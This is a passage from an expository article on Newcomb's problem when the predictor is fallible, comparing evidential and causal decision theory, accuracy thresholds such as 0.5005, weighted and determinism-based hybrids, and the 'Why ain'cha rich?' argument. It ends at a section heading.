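# Newcomb's problem when the predictor is fallible or a peer

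## The two boxes and the two ways of valuing a choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which act a person should choose given what she believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. It involves two boxes of money, a predictor and a single choice. Philosophers still disagree about the choice. The underlying general question is whether a good reason for an act must be that the act will bring about something good, or whether it is enough that the act would be a sign of something good.

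Nozick did not require the predictor to be all-knowing. A predictor who makes mistakes, or who has only ordinary human abilities, gives the chooser more to think about than a perfect one does.

### The set-up

Nozick restated the problem in Scientific American in 1974, in a letter that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. One box holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. Before you choose, a Being has predicted what you will do. It put the million in the second box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both or let a random event, such as a coin toss, decide. The Being need not be supernatural. Nozick suggested a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of terrestrial psychology and first measures the state of your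 brain.

Both boxes were opaque in the 1969 version, as Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Later writers usually make the box with the thousand transparent, which makes the problem easier to describe without changing its structure. One-boxing means taking only the opaque box, and two-boxing means taking both. M stands for the million and K for the thousand.

The statistician Neal (2026) spells out the order of events in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. First, the predictor examines the chooser to gather the last of the information it will use, such as measurements of her body or brain, which it considers alongside facts about her history, such as her age and grades. The predictor then makes its forecast and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The chooser deliberates only after this, for as long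 as she likes. She needs this time because any thinking she does before the forecast might influence it, and then one-boxing could have an ordinary causal payoff.

While she deliberates, she knows all of this, including how reliable the predictor is, but she does not know the forecast. In Nozick's telling, she also knows that the Being has often been right, both about her in other situations and about other people in this one, and that her choice does not cause the forecast, since Nozick expressly set aside influence backwards in time. Neal adds conditions that most writers leave unstated: she cares only about the money, an extra dollar is worth the same to her at every level of wealth, and she plays only once, so she has no reputation to protect.

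Her options and their outcomes are these:

| | Forecast of one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast of two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

### The case for one box and the case for two

The argument for one box starts from the predictor's reliability. If the forecast is right 90% of the time whichever choice the person makes (Schmidtz and Wright's figure for Nozick's "enormous confidence"), someone who takes one box has a 0.9 chance of M, worth $900,000 on average. Someone who takes both has a 0.1 chance of M + K and a 0.9 chance of K, worth $101,000. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, as in the lecture notes of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), the averages are $990,000 and $11,000. One-boxing still has the higher average at much lower accuracies, down to a threshold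 that depends on the ratio of K to M.

The argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on probabilities. One act dominates another when it has the better outcome in every state of the world. The opaque box is already either full or empty. If it is full, taking both boxes yields M + K and taking one yields M. If it is empty, taking both yields K and taking one yields nothing. Two-boxing is better by K in both columns of the table, so it dominates.

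The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who helped prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She would signal "both" whether she saw an empty box or a million. You know her advice before she gives it, so you could follow it even if there were no such friend.

Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American thought the dominance argument was an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was too simple. The two-boxer fully expects to get only $1,000, and she still thinks she chose correctly, because she thinks a person like her never had a chance at the million. One-boxers find this hard to accept and ask why people who choose so rationally end up with so little. The textbook defends two-boxers with a comparison to air travel. Business class passengers are richer than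 economy passengers, but buying the more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. This comparison makes two-boxing look slightly better than it should. A passenger knows her bank balance before she buys the ticket, so her purchase gives her no new evidence about her wealth, whereas the chooser cannot see into the box and her own choice is the best evidence she has about what it contains.

Whether two-boxing dominates depends on how the table divides up the possibilities. Nozick's letter has a second table, whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". One-boxing then pays M or nothing, and two-boxing pays K or M + K. Neither row is better in both columns, so dominance no longer applies and the choice depends on the predictor's accuracy. Nozick had considered a rule for choosing between the tables. It applies dominance only when the probabilities of the columns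 do not vary with the act. Otherwise, it uses expected values calculated from the probabilities given each act, and here that favors one-boxing.

Nozick rejected the rule because of a different case. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died of an inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarly pursuits. T had neither the gene nor the tendency. The man would slightly prefer being an academic to being a professional baseball player. If he goes to graduate school, that is evidence that S was his father and that he will die young; if he plays baseball, that is evidence that T was his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the man should therefore play baseball, because his choice can change only his estimate of who his father was. Yet the probabilities of the states vary with the act here, just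 as they do in Newcomb's problem. Nozick concluded that dominance fails only where the act influences the state, and that in Newcomb's problem the act has no such influence.

He cautioned that a clear case does not settle a hard one, since whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who draws the parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem seems less clear, and the explanation must not itself be a reason for a different answer. Of the first 148 letters from readers, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the rest proposed some form of cheating or rejected the problem as impossible.

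### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each argument has a general theory behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the chooser to pick the act with the highest expected value conditional on her performing it. The formula comes from Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, which Armendt summarises:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over the possible states of the world, u(A & S) is the value of the outcome of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the chooser's probability for S given that she does A.

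Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to pick the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. For states that lie beyond the act's influence, such as the contents of a box that somebody filled last night, the formula is:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A & S)

The only change is that P(S) replaces P(S | A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces several ways causal theorists reach this result. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 that the chooser should use the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, S would obtain". Her choice does not cause the forecast, so the probability that the box would be full if she took one box, or if she took both, is the probability that it is full. In 1981, David Lewis instead included the facts about what depends causally on what in the description of the states, and weighted those states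 by their unconditional probabilities. Both versions favor taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The quarrel is narrower than the names suggest. Both theories allow a student to count the fact that studying raises her chance of passing an exam, because studying really does raise it. They part company only where an act is evidence for a state that it does not influence. For the two boxes, the sums are:

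| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | P(full \| one) × M | P(full) × M |
| Take both boxes | P(full \| both) × M + K | P(full) × M + K |

Under CDT the two entries differ by K, whatever the probability that the box is full. A chooser therefore has the same reason to take both boxes whether she is almost certain that it is empty or almost certain that it is full. Under EDT the probability of a full box changes from row to row, and with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has a $799,000 advantage. The theories differ here only in how they treat this probability. They share the payoffs, the utilities and the rule of choosing the largest total.

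Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published and elaborated Stalnaker's proposal in 1978, described the first quantity as the news value of an act and the second as its efficacy in attaining goals. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a follower of EDT should pay to avoid news. The predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless she pays £100,000. Once she has seen the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, and people who take both boxes mostly find the opaque one empty. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, she expects to end up with £850,000 if she pays and then one-boxes, and £51,000 if she looks. A causal theorist would say she is paying to avoid learning something already settled.

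Schmidtz and Wright suspect that much of the disagreement comes from doubt about Nozick's stipulation that your choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box. If you are walking out of the door with that box under your arm and somebody offers you a thousand dollars, you take it. If the box is on a distant stage and the predictor is also a magician, a million dollars is a lot to stake on the stipulation. On their view, a person who knows that her choice has no influence on the box should take both, but a person who cannot rule out some influence has reason to take one. Such doubt may well explain why many people hesitate, but it cannot explain the whole dispute, because a defender of EDT can fully accept the stipulation and still take one box, since EDT's formula does not require a causal link between the choice and the contents.

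Policy-based theories, such as functional and updateless decision theory, evaluate the rule or computation that produces the act rather than the act alone. The Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem* describes the principle as deciding as though one were choosing the output of one's own decision algorithm. That choice bears on the forecast as well as the act, so the principle favours taking one box.

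### Why the omniscient predictor is a special case

Nozick wrote that the Being will "almost certainly" have foreseen the choice. Neal goes further and requires the predictor to be part of the physical world, with no direct sight of the future. He measures its accuracy by R, the probability that the forecast is right given the choice made, which he usually takes to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Omniscience is the limit R = 1, and it does something to the table that no smaller value does:

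| | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | M | impossible |
| Take both boxes | impossible | K |

With only two cells left, the choice looks like a plain one between a million and a thousand. Schmidtz and Wright report that Nozick, a two-boxer, found the case for taking one box compelling when the chooser knows that the predictor is never wrong. This commits him to the awkward view that she should take both boxes if the predictor errs once in a billion forecasts but only one if it never errs, although her influence over the box is the same in both cases.

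The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with support from Howard Sobel, defends the more consistent line that the one-boxer is certain to get M but would still have done better by taking both boxes. Dominance compares two outcomes in the same column, but when the predictor is infallible, only one outcome in each column is possible. The causal theorist must therefore appeal to what would have happened in a case that the set-up excludes. Whether she may do so is a hard question about counterfactuals. It does not arise with a fallible predictor, because all four cells are possible.

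A predictor can also have a perfect record without any skill at prediction. Schmidtz and Wright imagine a predictor who has no million dollars and never puts anything in the opaque box. A helper explains this to every chooser, so they all take both boxes, which is obviously correct, and the predictor is never wrong. The example relies on a distinction Isaac Levi drew in 1975 between how often the forecasts are right overall and how often they are right given each choice. Suppose a predictor always forecasts two-boxing and 99% of the people it meets take both boxes. It is right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. The argument for taking one box depends on the accuracy given each choice, which is why R is defined as it is.

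A predictor can fall short of omniscience in four ways. The simplest is that it sometimes errs, so R is below 1. It may also have only partial information about the chooser, such as her age, her schooling and statistics on people like her, in which case she may know things about herself that bear on whether the forecast is right. It may run an imperfect copy of her reasoning that sometimes reaches a different answer from hers. Finally, it may be an agent that can reason as the chooser does, so that she can try to predict its forecast while it tries to predict her choice.

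## How accurate the predictor must be

When the predictor's accuracy R is below 1, EDT still recommends taking one box unless the predictor is no better than a coin toss, or only barely better. CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the value of R.

### The evidential threshold

Under EDT, taking one box is worth R × M, because the opaque box is full with probability R given that choice. A two-boxer finds it full only if the predictor has made a mistake, so taking both is worth (1 − R) × M + K. One-boxing is better when

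R × M > (1 − R) × M + K

Collecting the terms in R gives 2R × M > M + K, and dividing by 2M gives the threshold:

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

With a million and a thousand dollars in the boxes, the break-even accuracy is 0.5005. Many of the Scientific American readers who favoured one box did this calculation themselves. According to Nozick's letter in Gardner, they saw no problem and would take one box at any accuracy from 0.5005 upwards.

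| Accuracy (R) | One box | Both boxes | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

At R = 0.5, the choice carries no information about the forecast, and the two-boxer averages $1,000 more, the amount in the transparent box. Each additional percentage point of accuracy shifts the difference by $20,000 in favor of one-boxing, since it raises the one-boxer's average by $10,000 and lowers the two-boxer's by the same amount.

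The threshold is so low that a chooser hardly needs to believe the predictor has any skill. Both expected values are linear in R, so if she is unsure what R is, only her average estimate matters. Suppose she is 99% sure that the predictor is guessing and gives a 1% chance to its being right 60% of the time. Her average is 0.501, which is above the threshold, so under EDT she should take one box. A track record could not easily correct her, because by the usual standard of two standard errors, it takes about 10,000 recorded forecasts to distinguish an accuracy of 0.51 from guessing, and about four million to distinguish 0.5005.

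CDT has no accuracy threshold for one-boxing, because two-boxing is always ahead by K. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* sets out the causal expected values of both choices for a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and the 99% appears in neither calculation. Accuracy can still change how much the chooser expects to win, because it can affect the probability that the box is full. If p is her probability that she will take one box, the probability that the box is full is pR + (1 − p)(1 − R). With p at 0.9, this is 0.892 when R is 0.99 and 0.58 when R is 0.6. One-boxing and two-boxing then have causal values of $892,000 and $893,000 with the better predictor, and $580,000 and $581,000 with the worse one.

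### Stakes, wealth and unequal accuracies

The threshold depends only on the ratio of K to M, so doubling both sums doesn't change it. If M is only ten times K, the threshold rises to 0.55. Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024), in *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, work through such a case, with $10 and $1 in the boxes and a predictor who is right 80% of the time. Taking only the opaque box is worth $8 on average, and taking both is worth $3. They remark that one-boxing makes less sense than it does with a perfect predictor. Its advantage does fall from $9 to $5, but EDT still favors one-boxing as long as accuracy is above 0.55. With $900,000 in the transparent box and a million in the other, the threshold would be 0.95.

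These figures treat every dollar as equally valuable. Neal points out that one can drop this assumption and adjust the sums of money until the differences in utility have the original ratios. Alternatively, one can leave the sums alone and move the threshold. If u is the chooser's utility for each total, EDT favours one box when

R > [u(M + K) − u(0)] / [u(M + K) − u(0) + u(M) − u(K)]

A common model of risk aversion makes utility the logarithm of total wealth, so the value of a gain depends on its size relative to what a person already has. For someone with $50,000, the threshold is about 0.502. For someone with $1,000, who would double their wealth by taking the transparent box, it is about 0.526. Risk aversion raises the threshold because the sure thousand becomes more valuable relative to the million, but the effect is small in these cases.

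The political scientist William Riker suggested to Scientific American that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in their utility curves for money. Nozick replied in Gardner that the two camps could make the same choices in the ordinary gambles economists use to measure such curves. The formula supports his reply. For EDT to recommend both boxes at an accuracy of 0.9, the first $1,000 would have to be worth about eight times as much to the chooser as the next $999,000. That might be true of someone who needs exactly $1,000 tonight to save her life, but few two-boxers are in that position. CDT recommends both boxes whatever the curve, because anyone who prefers more money to less prefers M + K to M, and K to nothing.

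The predictor may also be better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, a possibility that Neal allows for and sets aside for simplicity. Let R₁ be the probability that the forecast is right given that she takes one box, and R₂ the same given that she takes both. One-boxing is worth R₁ × M and two-boxing is worth (1 − R₂) × M + K, so EDT favours one box when

R₁ + R₂ > 1 + K/M

With the usual sums, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. This means the box must be full more often for one-boxers than for two-boxers, by more than 0.1 percentage points. A predictor who recognises only 30% of one-boxers but 80% of two-boxers meets this condition. Although it is wrong about most one-boxers, they average $300,000 against the two-boxers' $201,000. A predictor who always forecasts two-boxing has accuracies of 0 and 1, which add up to 1, so EDT recommends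 taking both boxes.

A record of successful forecasts can be hard to interpret. Schmidtz and Wright note, following Isaac Levi, that "right 90% of the time" could naturally mean that 90% of the people forecast to take one box do so. Imagine 1,000 choosers. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for ten of them, and nine take one box. It forecasts two-boxing for the other 990, and 891 take both. Both kinds of forecast are right 90% of the time, yet only nine of the 108 people who took one box found the million. R₁, the predictor's accuracy among one-boxers, is therefore about 0.08. EDT still recommends one box, since R₂, its accuracy among two-boxers, is almost 1. But one-boxers average about $83,000, far less than the $900,000 they might have expected from a predictor described as 90% accurate.

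### Nozick's remark about 60%

Nozick doubted that calculations like these explain why people take one box. In his 1969 essay, he wrote that if the predictor were right with probability 0.6, everyone would take both boxes, even though the expected value of taking one box would be $199,000 higher.

This is too strong as a claim about people. Nozick reported that many letter-writers named 0.5005 as their cutoff, which committed them to taking one box at 0.6. They were readers who enjoyed puzzles and had no money at stake, so their letters show only that some people hold this opinion. Experiments in which people actually make the choice are better evidence of how common it is.

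The remark works better as a challenge to someone who takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is 0.99 but both when it is 0.6. Expected value cannot be her whole reason for taking one box at 0.99, because it also favours one box at 0.6. Risk aversion is unlikely to reconcile her choices, since she would have to value the first thousand dollars more than about half as much as the next $999,000. She might doubt that a stated accuracy of 0.6 applies to her, which is reasonable if the predictor works from statistics. Otherwise, something about near-certainty is influencing her, and she needs to explain what it is and why it should matter.

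Neal argues for taking both boxes by describing predictors who could exist with present technology and who are far from perfect but accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. He hopes everyone will see that taking both boxes is the right choice in these cases. A committed follower of EDT has no reason to agree. If the predictor's accuracy is 0.6, about 600 of every thousand one-boxers would be millionaires, compared with about 400 of every thousand two-boxers. The follower of EDT can say that the intuition for two boxes comes from underrating this modest statistical difference.

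### From certainty down to the threshold

One-boxers can also start their argument with a predictor who is certain to be right. Many people who take both boxes in the standard problem, including Nozick, hesitate in this case. The argument has three premises.

1. If the chooser is certain that the forecast is right, she should take one box.
2. If she should take one box when she is certain, she should still do so when the forecast has a tiny chance of being wrong.
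3. The same holds for each further small drop in accuracy, for as long as one-boxing has the higher expected value given the act.

It follows that she should take one box at every accuracy above 0.5005.

The second premise is plausible because one-boxing starts with such a large lead. When the forecast is certain to be right, one-boxing is worth $999,000 more than two-boxing. An error rate of one in a billion reduces this lead by a fifth of a cent. It would be strange if so small a change turned a clear case for one box into a case for two. The third premise resembles the claim that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something less than a heap, and reasoning of that kind can lead from a truth to a falsehood. EDT avoids the usual problem with such reasoning because its verdict changes at a definite point, an accuracy of 0.5005, where the two choices are worth the same.

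However, someone who shares Nozick's intuition about 0.6 can run the argument upwards. If two-boxing is right at 0.6, it should be right at 0.601, and so on to just below certainty. Anyone who favours one-boxing at certainty and two-boxing at 0.6 must therefore say where the verdict changes and why it changes there, though the small steps alone don't favour either side.

A strict causal theorist rejects the first premise and recommends both boxes even at R = 1. This makes her position simple, but the same way of reckoning leads to trouble in a case due to the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Kment presents a version of it in which you are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You must either raise your arm or keep it down, and the payoffs are these:

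| | The past and the laws guarantee that you keep your arm down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep your arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

Raising your arm is better by $9 in each column, and you cannot influence the past or the laws, so CDT in its usual form recommends raising it. But if you raise it, you can be certain that the past and the laws did not guarantee that you would keep it down, so you are sure to lose a dollar. If you keep it down, you are sure to win a dollar. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that you should keep it down. If they are right, dominance cannot be trusted when some cells of the table are impossible, and the argument for taking two boxes against a forecast that is certain to be right relied on dominance.

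James Joyce, a causal theorist, defends CDT's verdict in a close variant of this case. As Kment reports, Joyce thinks a person whose act is already determined faces no real choice, so she should compare her options on the assumption that it is not determined. Kment answers with another bet, in which you are almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it costs you $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. On Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win $1. That is hard to accept, which seems to count against Joyce's way of defending CDT.

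One can also accept the first premise and reject the second by treating certainty as different in kind. Any chance of error makes the two outcomes that certainty rules out possible again, which restores the dominance argument. A defender of this view can add that nobody could have grounds for complete certainty about a physical predictor, so no real chooser would face the case where the verdict changes. This makes the jump harmless in practice, but it doesn't explain why a one-in-a-billion chance of error should matter so much.

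Neal's view suggests a better place for a break in the range of accuracies. He argues that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that CDT itself would then recommend taking one box. If so, as accuracy falls from near-perfection to 0.9 or 0.6, the predictor must at some point be working in a different way, and the causal facts that matter to the chooser may change too.

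### Giving weight to both theories

The verdict can also change gradually. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed that a chooser calculate both the causal and the evidential value of each act, multiply each by a weight that reflects her confidence in that way of reasoning, and add the results. Schmidtz and Wright quote his reason, which was that it would be "unreasonable to place absolute confidence in any one particular line of reasoning" for such cases. If the weights add up to 1 and w is the weight on evidential value, an act A is worth

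w × (evidential value of A) + (1 − w) × (causal value of A)

On the causal side, one-boxing is behind by K. On the evidential side, it is ahead by (2R − 1) × M − K. Combining the two with their weights gives w × (2R − 1) × M − K, so one-boxing wins when

R > 1/2 + K/(2wM)

This is the evidential threshold with K replaced by K/w. The less confidence the chooser has in evidential reasoning, the more accurate the predictor must be.

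| Weight on evidential value (w) | Accuracy above which one-boxing wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5005 |
| 0.5 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | never |

The proposal lets a person accept the first two premises of the continuity argument and still switch to taking both boxes at an accuracy well above 0.5005. It also makes sense of how people respond to the stakes. As Schmidtz and Wright observe, someone absolutely confident in dominance would take both boxes even if the transparent one held a single dollar, and someone absolutely confident in expected utility would take only the opaque box even if the transparent one held nearly a million. The second claim holds only if the predictor is very accurate, since at R = 0.9 EDT switches to both boxes once K passes $800,000. A chooser who weights the theories equally would switch at $400,000.

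But the weights needed to fit Nozick's own intuitions are odd. A chooser who takes one box at an accuracy of 0.99 and both at 0.6 must give evidential value a weight between about 0.001 and 0.005. If she takes both boxes at 0.99 and only one when the forecast is certain, the weight must be between 0.001 and 0.00102. Someone who is 99% confident in CDT, and sets her weights accordingly, will take one box at any accuracy above 0.55. M is a thousand times K, so even slight doubt about CDT gives evidential value enough weight to outweigh the sure thousand. A causal theorist may reasonably object that if evidential value is no reason for acting, its size is irrelevant.

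### Whether something already settles the act

Kment also combines the two theories, but his weights depend on whether the chooser thinks that facts beyond her influence already settle what she will do, not on how confident she is in each theory. Those facts include the laws of nature and, as long as causes do not run backwards, the past.

He starts from a principle he calls Fixity, which says that when the chooser evaluates an option, she must hold on to everything she is certain of that her decision does not causally affect. Setting such facts aside would be wishful thinking. If she is certain that the past and the laws of nature guarantee a correct forecast, she must hold on to that too, so she cannot count the possibility of taking both boxes and finding a million in favor of two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, without any assumption that her choice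 influences what is in the box.

His general rule adds that she should evaluate each option on the assumption that the facts beyond her influence leave it possible. The value of an option A is then

w(A) × (evidential value of A if those facts settle her act) + (1 − w(A)) × (causal value of A if they do not)

where w(A) is her probability that they settle her act, given that they leave A possible. If she is certain that they settle it, the rule gives the same values as EDT. If she is certain that they don't, it gives the same values as CDT.

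For an intermediate case, suppose she thinks it 50% likely that facts beyond her influence settle her act, thinks one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely whether or not they do, and trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time in either case. The probability is then 1/2 that nothing settles her act, 1/4 that something settles it as one-boxing, and 1/4 that something settles it as two-boxing. When she evaluates one-boxing, she excludes the last possibility, so w is 1/4 out of 3/4, or one third. One-boxing is then worth about $663,000 and two-boxing about $338,000. With the other assumptions unchanged, she should take one box if she thinks the chance that something settles her act is above about 0.2%. For anyone who takes determinism seriously, Kment's theory is therefore close to EDT in practice, although its reasons are quite different.

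On this theory, whether the continuity argument works depends on how the chooser thinks her act comes about, and the predictor's accuracy does not determine that view. If she is certain that the past and the laws of nature settle her act, the argument works for accuracies down to 0.5005. If she is certain that nothing settles it, the argument's first premise fails, and she should take both boxes even if she is certain that the prediction is right.

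The values of the two acts still jump, which Kment discusses as an objection, citing earlier work by Teddy Seidenfeld and by Ahmed. Suppose a chooser trusts the forecast to 99% and thinks the box equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the past and the laws give one of her two acts a chance of 0.9999 without guaranteeing it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The values are the same if the chance is 0.99999, or anything else short of a guarantee. Once she is certain of a guarantee, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

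Kment replies that a sudden change in the values is unsurprising when the probabilities behind them also change suddenly. While nothing guarantees her act, both options are possible, so assuming that one-boxing is possible gives her no evidence about what is in the box. Once something does guarantee her act, one-boxing is possible only if she is going to do it, and the probability of a full box, assuming that one-boxing is possible, jumps from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump itself implausible can still take it as a reason to doubt that options should be evaluated in this way. The jump is less troubling because it occurs only when she goes from being certain that nothing guarantees her act to being certain that something does. If her confidence that something does rises gradually from zero, the values change smoothly.

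### Whether it matters that one-boxers end up richer

The most popular argument for taking one box needs no theory. One-boxers ask why two-boxers end up with so little money if they are so rational, an argument usually called "Why ain'cha rich?" *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* describes a superintelligence called Omega that has been right on each of 100 observed occasions, so everyone who took both boxes received only a thousand dollars. Even a predictor with an accuracy of 0.97 would make 100 correct predictions in a row only about one time in twenty.

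The argument looks different with a weak predictor. The table compares a thousand people of each kind at two accuracies, assuming the predictor performs exactly as expected.

| Out of 1,000 people of each kind | R = 0.99 | R = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers who get $1,000,000 | 990 | 510 |
| One-boxers who get nothing | 10 | 490 |
| Two-boxers who get $1,001,000 | 10 | 490 |
| Two-boxers who get $1,000 | 990 | 510 |
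| Average one-boxer | $990,000 | $510,000 |
| Average two-boxer | $11,000 | $491,000 |

If average winnings are the test of rational choice, one-boxing is the rational choice in both columns and at every accuracy above 0.5005. These averages are the same as EDT's expected values, so they give no independent support to EDT. The argument adds only the picture of one group as rich and the other as poor, and that picture is wrong at 0.51. If we pick a one-boxer and a two-boxer at random, the one-boxer has won more only if the predictor was right about both, which has a probability of 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. In the other 74% of pairs the two-boxer has won more, usually by exactly $1,000. The one-boxer wins more in most pairs only when accuracy exceeds about 0.71. This doesn't refute EDT, which is concerned with averages, but it suggests that some of the argument's appeal at 0.99 comes from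 how often one-boxers win more than two-boxers, which expected values do not measure.

Causal theorists reply that the comparison is unfair at any accuracy because the two groups had different opportunities. At 0.99, nearly all the one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and nearly all the two-boxers between nothing and $1,000. Among people whose boxes were full, the two-boxers left with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and the same is true among people whose boxes were empty. One-boxers are richer overall only because far more of them had full boxes, and their choices did not fill the boxes. The economist William Bamberger made a similar point in a letter to Scientific American, printed in Gardner. The one-boxer compares the average winnings of two groups of people instead of computing what he calls "the alternative payoffs of choosing one or two boxes for a given individual".

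Nozick thought that Bamberger had identified the problem without solving it, because the individual doesn't know which opportunity she has and must still decide which probabilities to use for her own payoffs. An evidentialist will say that the group averages are the best guide she has, and Schmidtz and Wright partly agree. If all they knew for sure was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, they would take one box. If the opaque box became transparent, they would take both, because the averages would no longer be relevant. They say the chooser switches because she has become more confident that her act cannot affect the contents. But she has also learned what the contents are, which is enough to explain the switch even if she was sure all along that her act had no effect.

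The reply about opportunities is easiest to accept when the predictor's accuracy is 0.51, because one-boxers and two-boxers then have almost the same opportunities. At that accuracy, 49% of two-boxers take home both the million and the extra thousand. At 0.99, 1% do, and with a predictor who cannot be wrong, none do.

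## Predictors that know only part of the chooser

A predictor may know only a few facts about each person, such as her age, schooling and brain size, and still have an excellent record. Whether that record gives a follower of EDT a reason to take one box depends on what the predictor has been right about and what the chooser knows that the predictor does not.

### What "usually right" can mean

According to Neal, Levi (1975) argued in *Newcomb's many problems* that the problem has no determinate answer if "highly accurate" means only that the predictor is nearly always right overall, not that it is nearly always right given each choice.

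The table compares two predictors. Each meets 1,000 people, of whom 50 take one box. The first forecasts two-boxing for everyone, so the forecast carries no information about the chooser. The second is right about 95% of one-boxers and 95% of two-boxers.

| | Always forecasts two boxes | Equally good with both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy among one-boxers | 0% | 95% |
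| Accuracy among two-boxers | 100% | 95% |
| Share of one-box forecasts that are right | no such forecasts | 50% |
| Share of two-box forecasts that are right | 95% | 99.7% |
| Average one-boxer | $0 | $950,000 |
| Average two-boxer | $1,000 | $51,000 |

The overall records are identical, yet EDT recommends both boxes in the left column and one box in the right. The 50% arises because the skilled predictor correctly forecasts one-boxing for 95% of the 50 one-boxers and wrongly forecasts it for 5% of the 950 two-boxers, which is the same number of people. Half of its one-box forecasts are therefore wrong.

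Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem, which was that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by predicting that for everyone. Stalnaker soon learned that he was wrong about how people would choose. Nozick's original wording, which Jeffrey quotes in the chapter *Decision*, does not exclude such a predictor, because it leaves open how many people in the predictor's record took one box. Neal thinks it natural to stipulate separate accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers, which measure the predictor's skill regardless of how many people make each choice. That settles how to read the puzzle, but a real person who had heard only of a good track record would still have to ask how often the predictor was right about one-boxers.

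One can also specify too much. Jeffrey points out that the accuracy given each choice, together with the chance of a choice given the forecast, fixes how likely the chooser is to make that choice. Let p be the chance of an empty box if she takes both, p′ the chance of an empty box if she takes one, and q the chance that she takes both if the box is empty. Then

odds that she takes both boxes = [q / (1 − q)] × [p′ / p]

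If the predictor is right 95% of the time in every one of these senses, the odds between her two choices are 19 × 1/19, or even. She would have to think herself equally likely to make either choice as long as the description held, which is strange for someone making up her mind. Jeffrey took this as a sign that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. His objection does not apply to a version that fixes only the accuracy given each choice, since q can then change as she deliberates.

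### Two games or one

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, also think the problem is underspecified, but for a different reason. They treat the arguments for one box and for two as correct solutions to different games. Newcomb told Benford, a physicist who had worked with him, that he himself would take one box because there was no point in fighting a God-like being.

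In the one-boxer's game, the predictor controls the probability of each forecast given each choice, and the chooser controls only her probability of taking one box. Her best strategy is to take one box. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor controls the probability of each forecast, and the chooser controls her probability of taking both boxes, which is the same whatever the forecast. Her best strategy is to take both.

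Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. Call the predictor's accuracy α and the chooser's probability of taking both boxes z. If the forecast was two-boxing, the odds that she takes both are αz to (1 − α)(1 − z). If it was one-boxing, they are (1 − α)z to α(1 − z). If her choice is independent of the forecast, these odds must be equal. Unless z is exactly 0 or 1, that requires α² = (1 − α)², which is false for any α above 1/2. The proof works as well at an accuracy of 0.51 as at 0.99, so they call the accuracy a red herring and conclude that the question is "not properly posed".

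Neal replies that the two-boxer's game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. A causal theorist can accept that the forecast and the choice are correlated, since she denies only that the choice influences the forecast. The proof refutes someone who takes both boxes because she thinks her choice is statistically independent of the forecast, but CDT does not assume this.

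Another reason for doubt is that Wolpert and Benford's analysis stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, even if the predictor just watches what the chooser takes. They present this as an advantage. But in that case, taking one box would cause the predictor to fill it, and CDT would recommend one-boxing too. The analysis treats the two cases alike, so it leaves out the fact that the causal theorist relies on, which is that the choice in Newcomb's problem cannot affect what is in the box.

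### The observer's accuracy and the chooser's own

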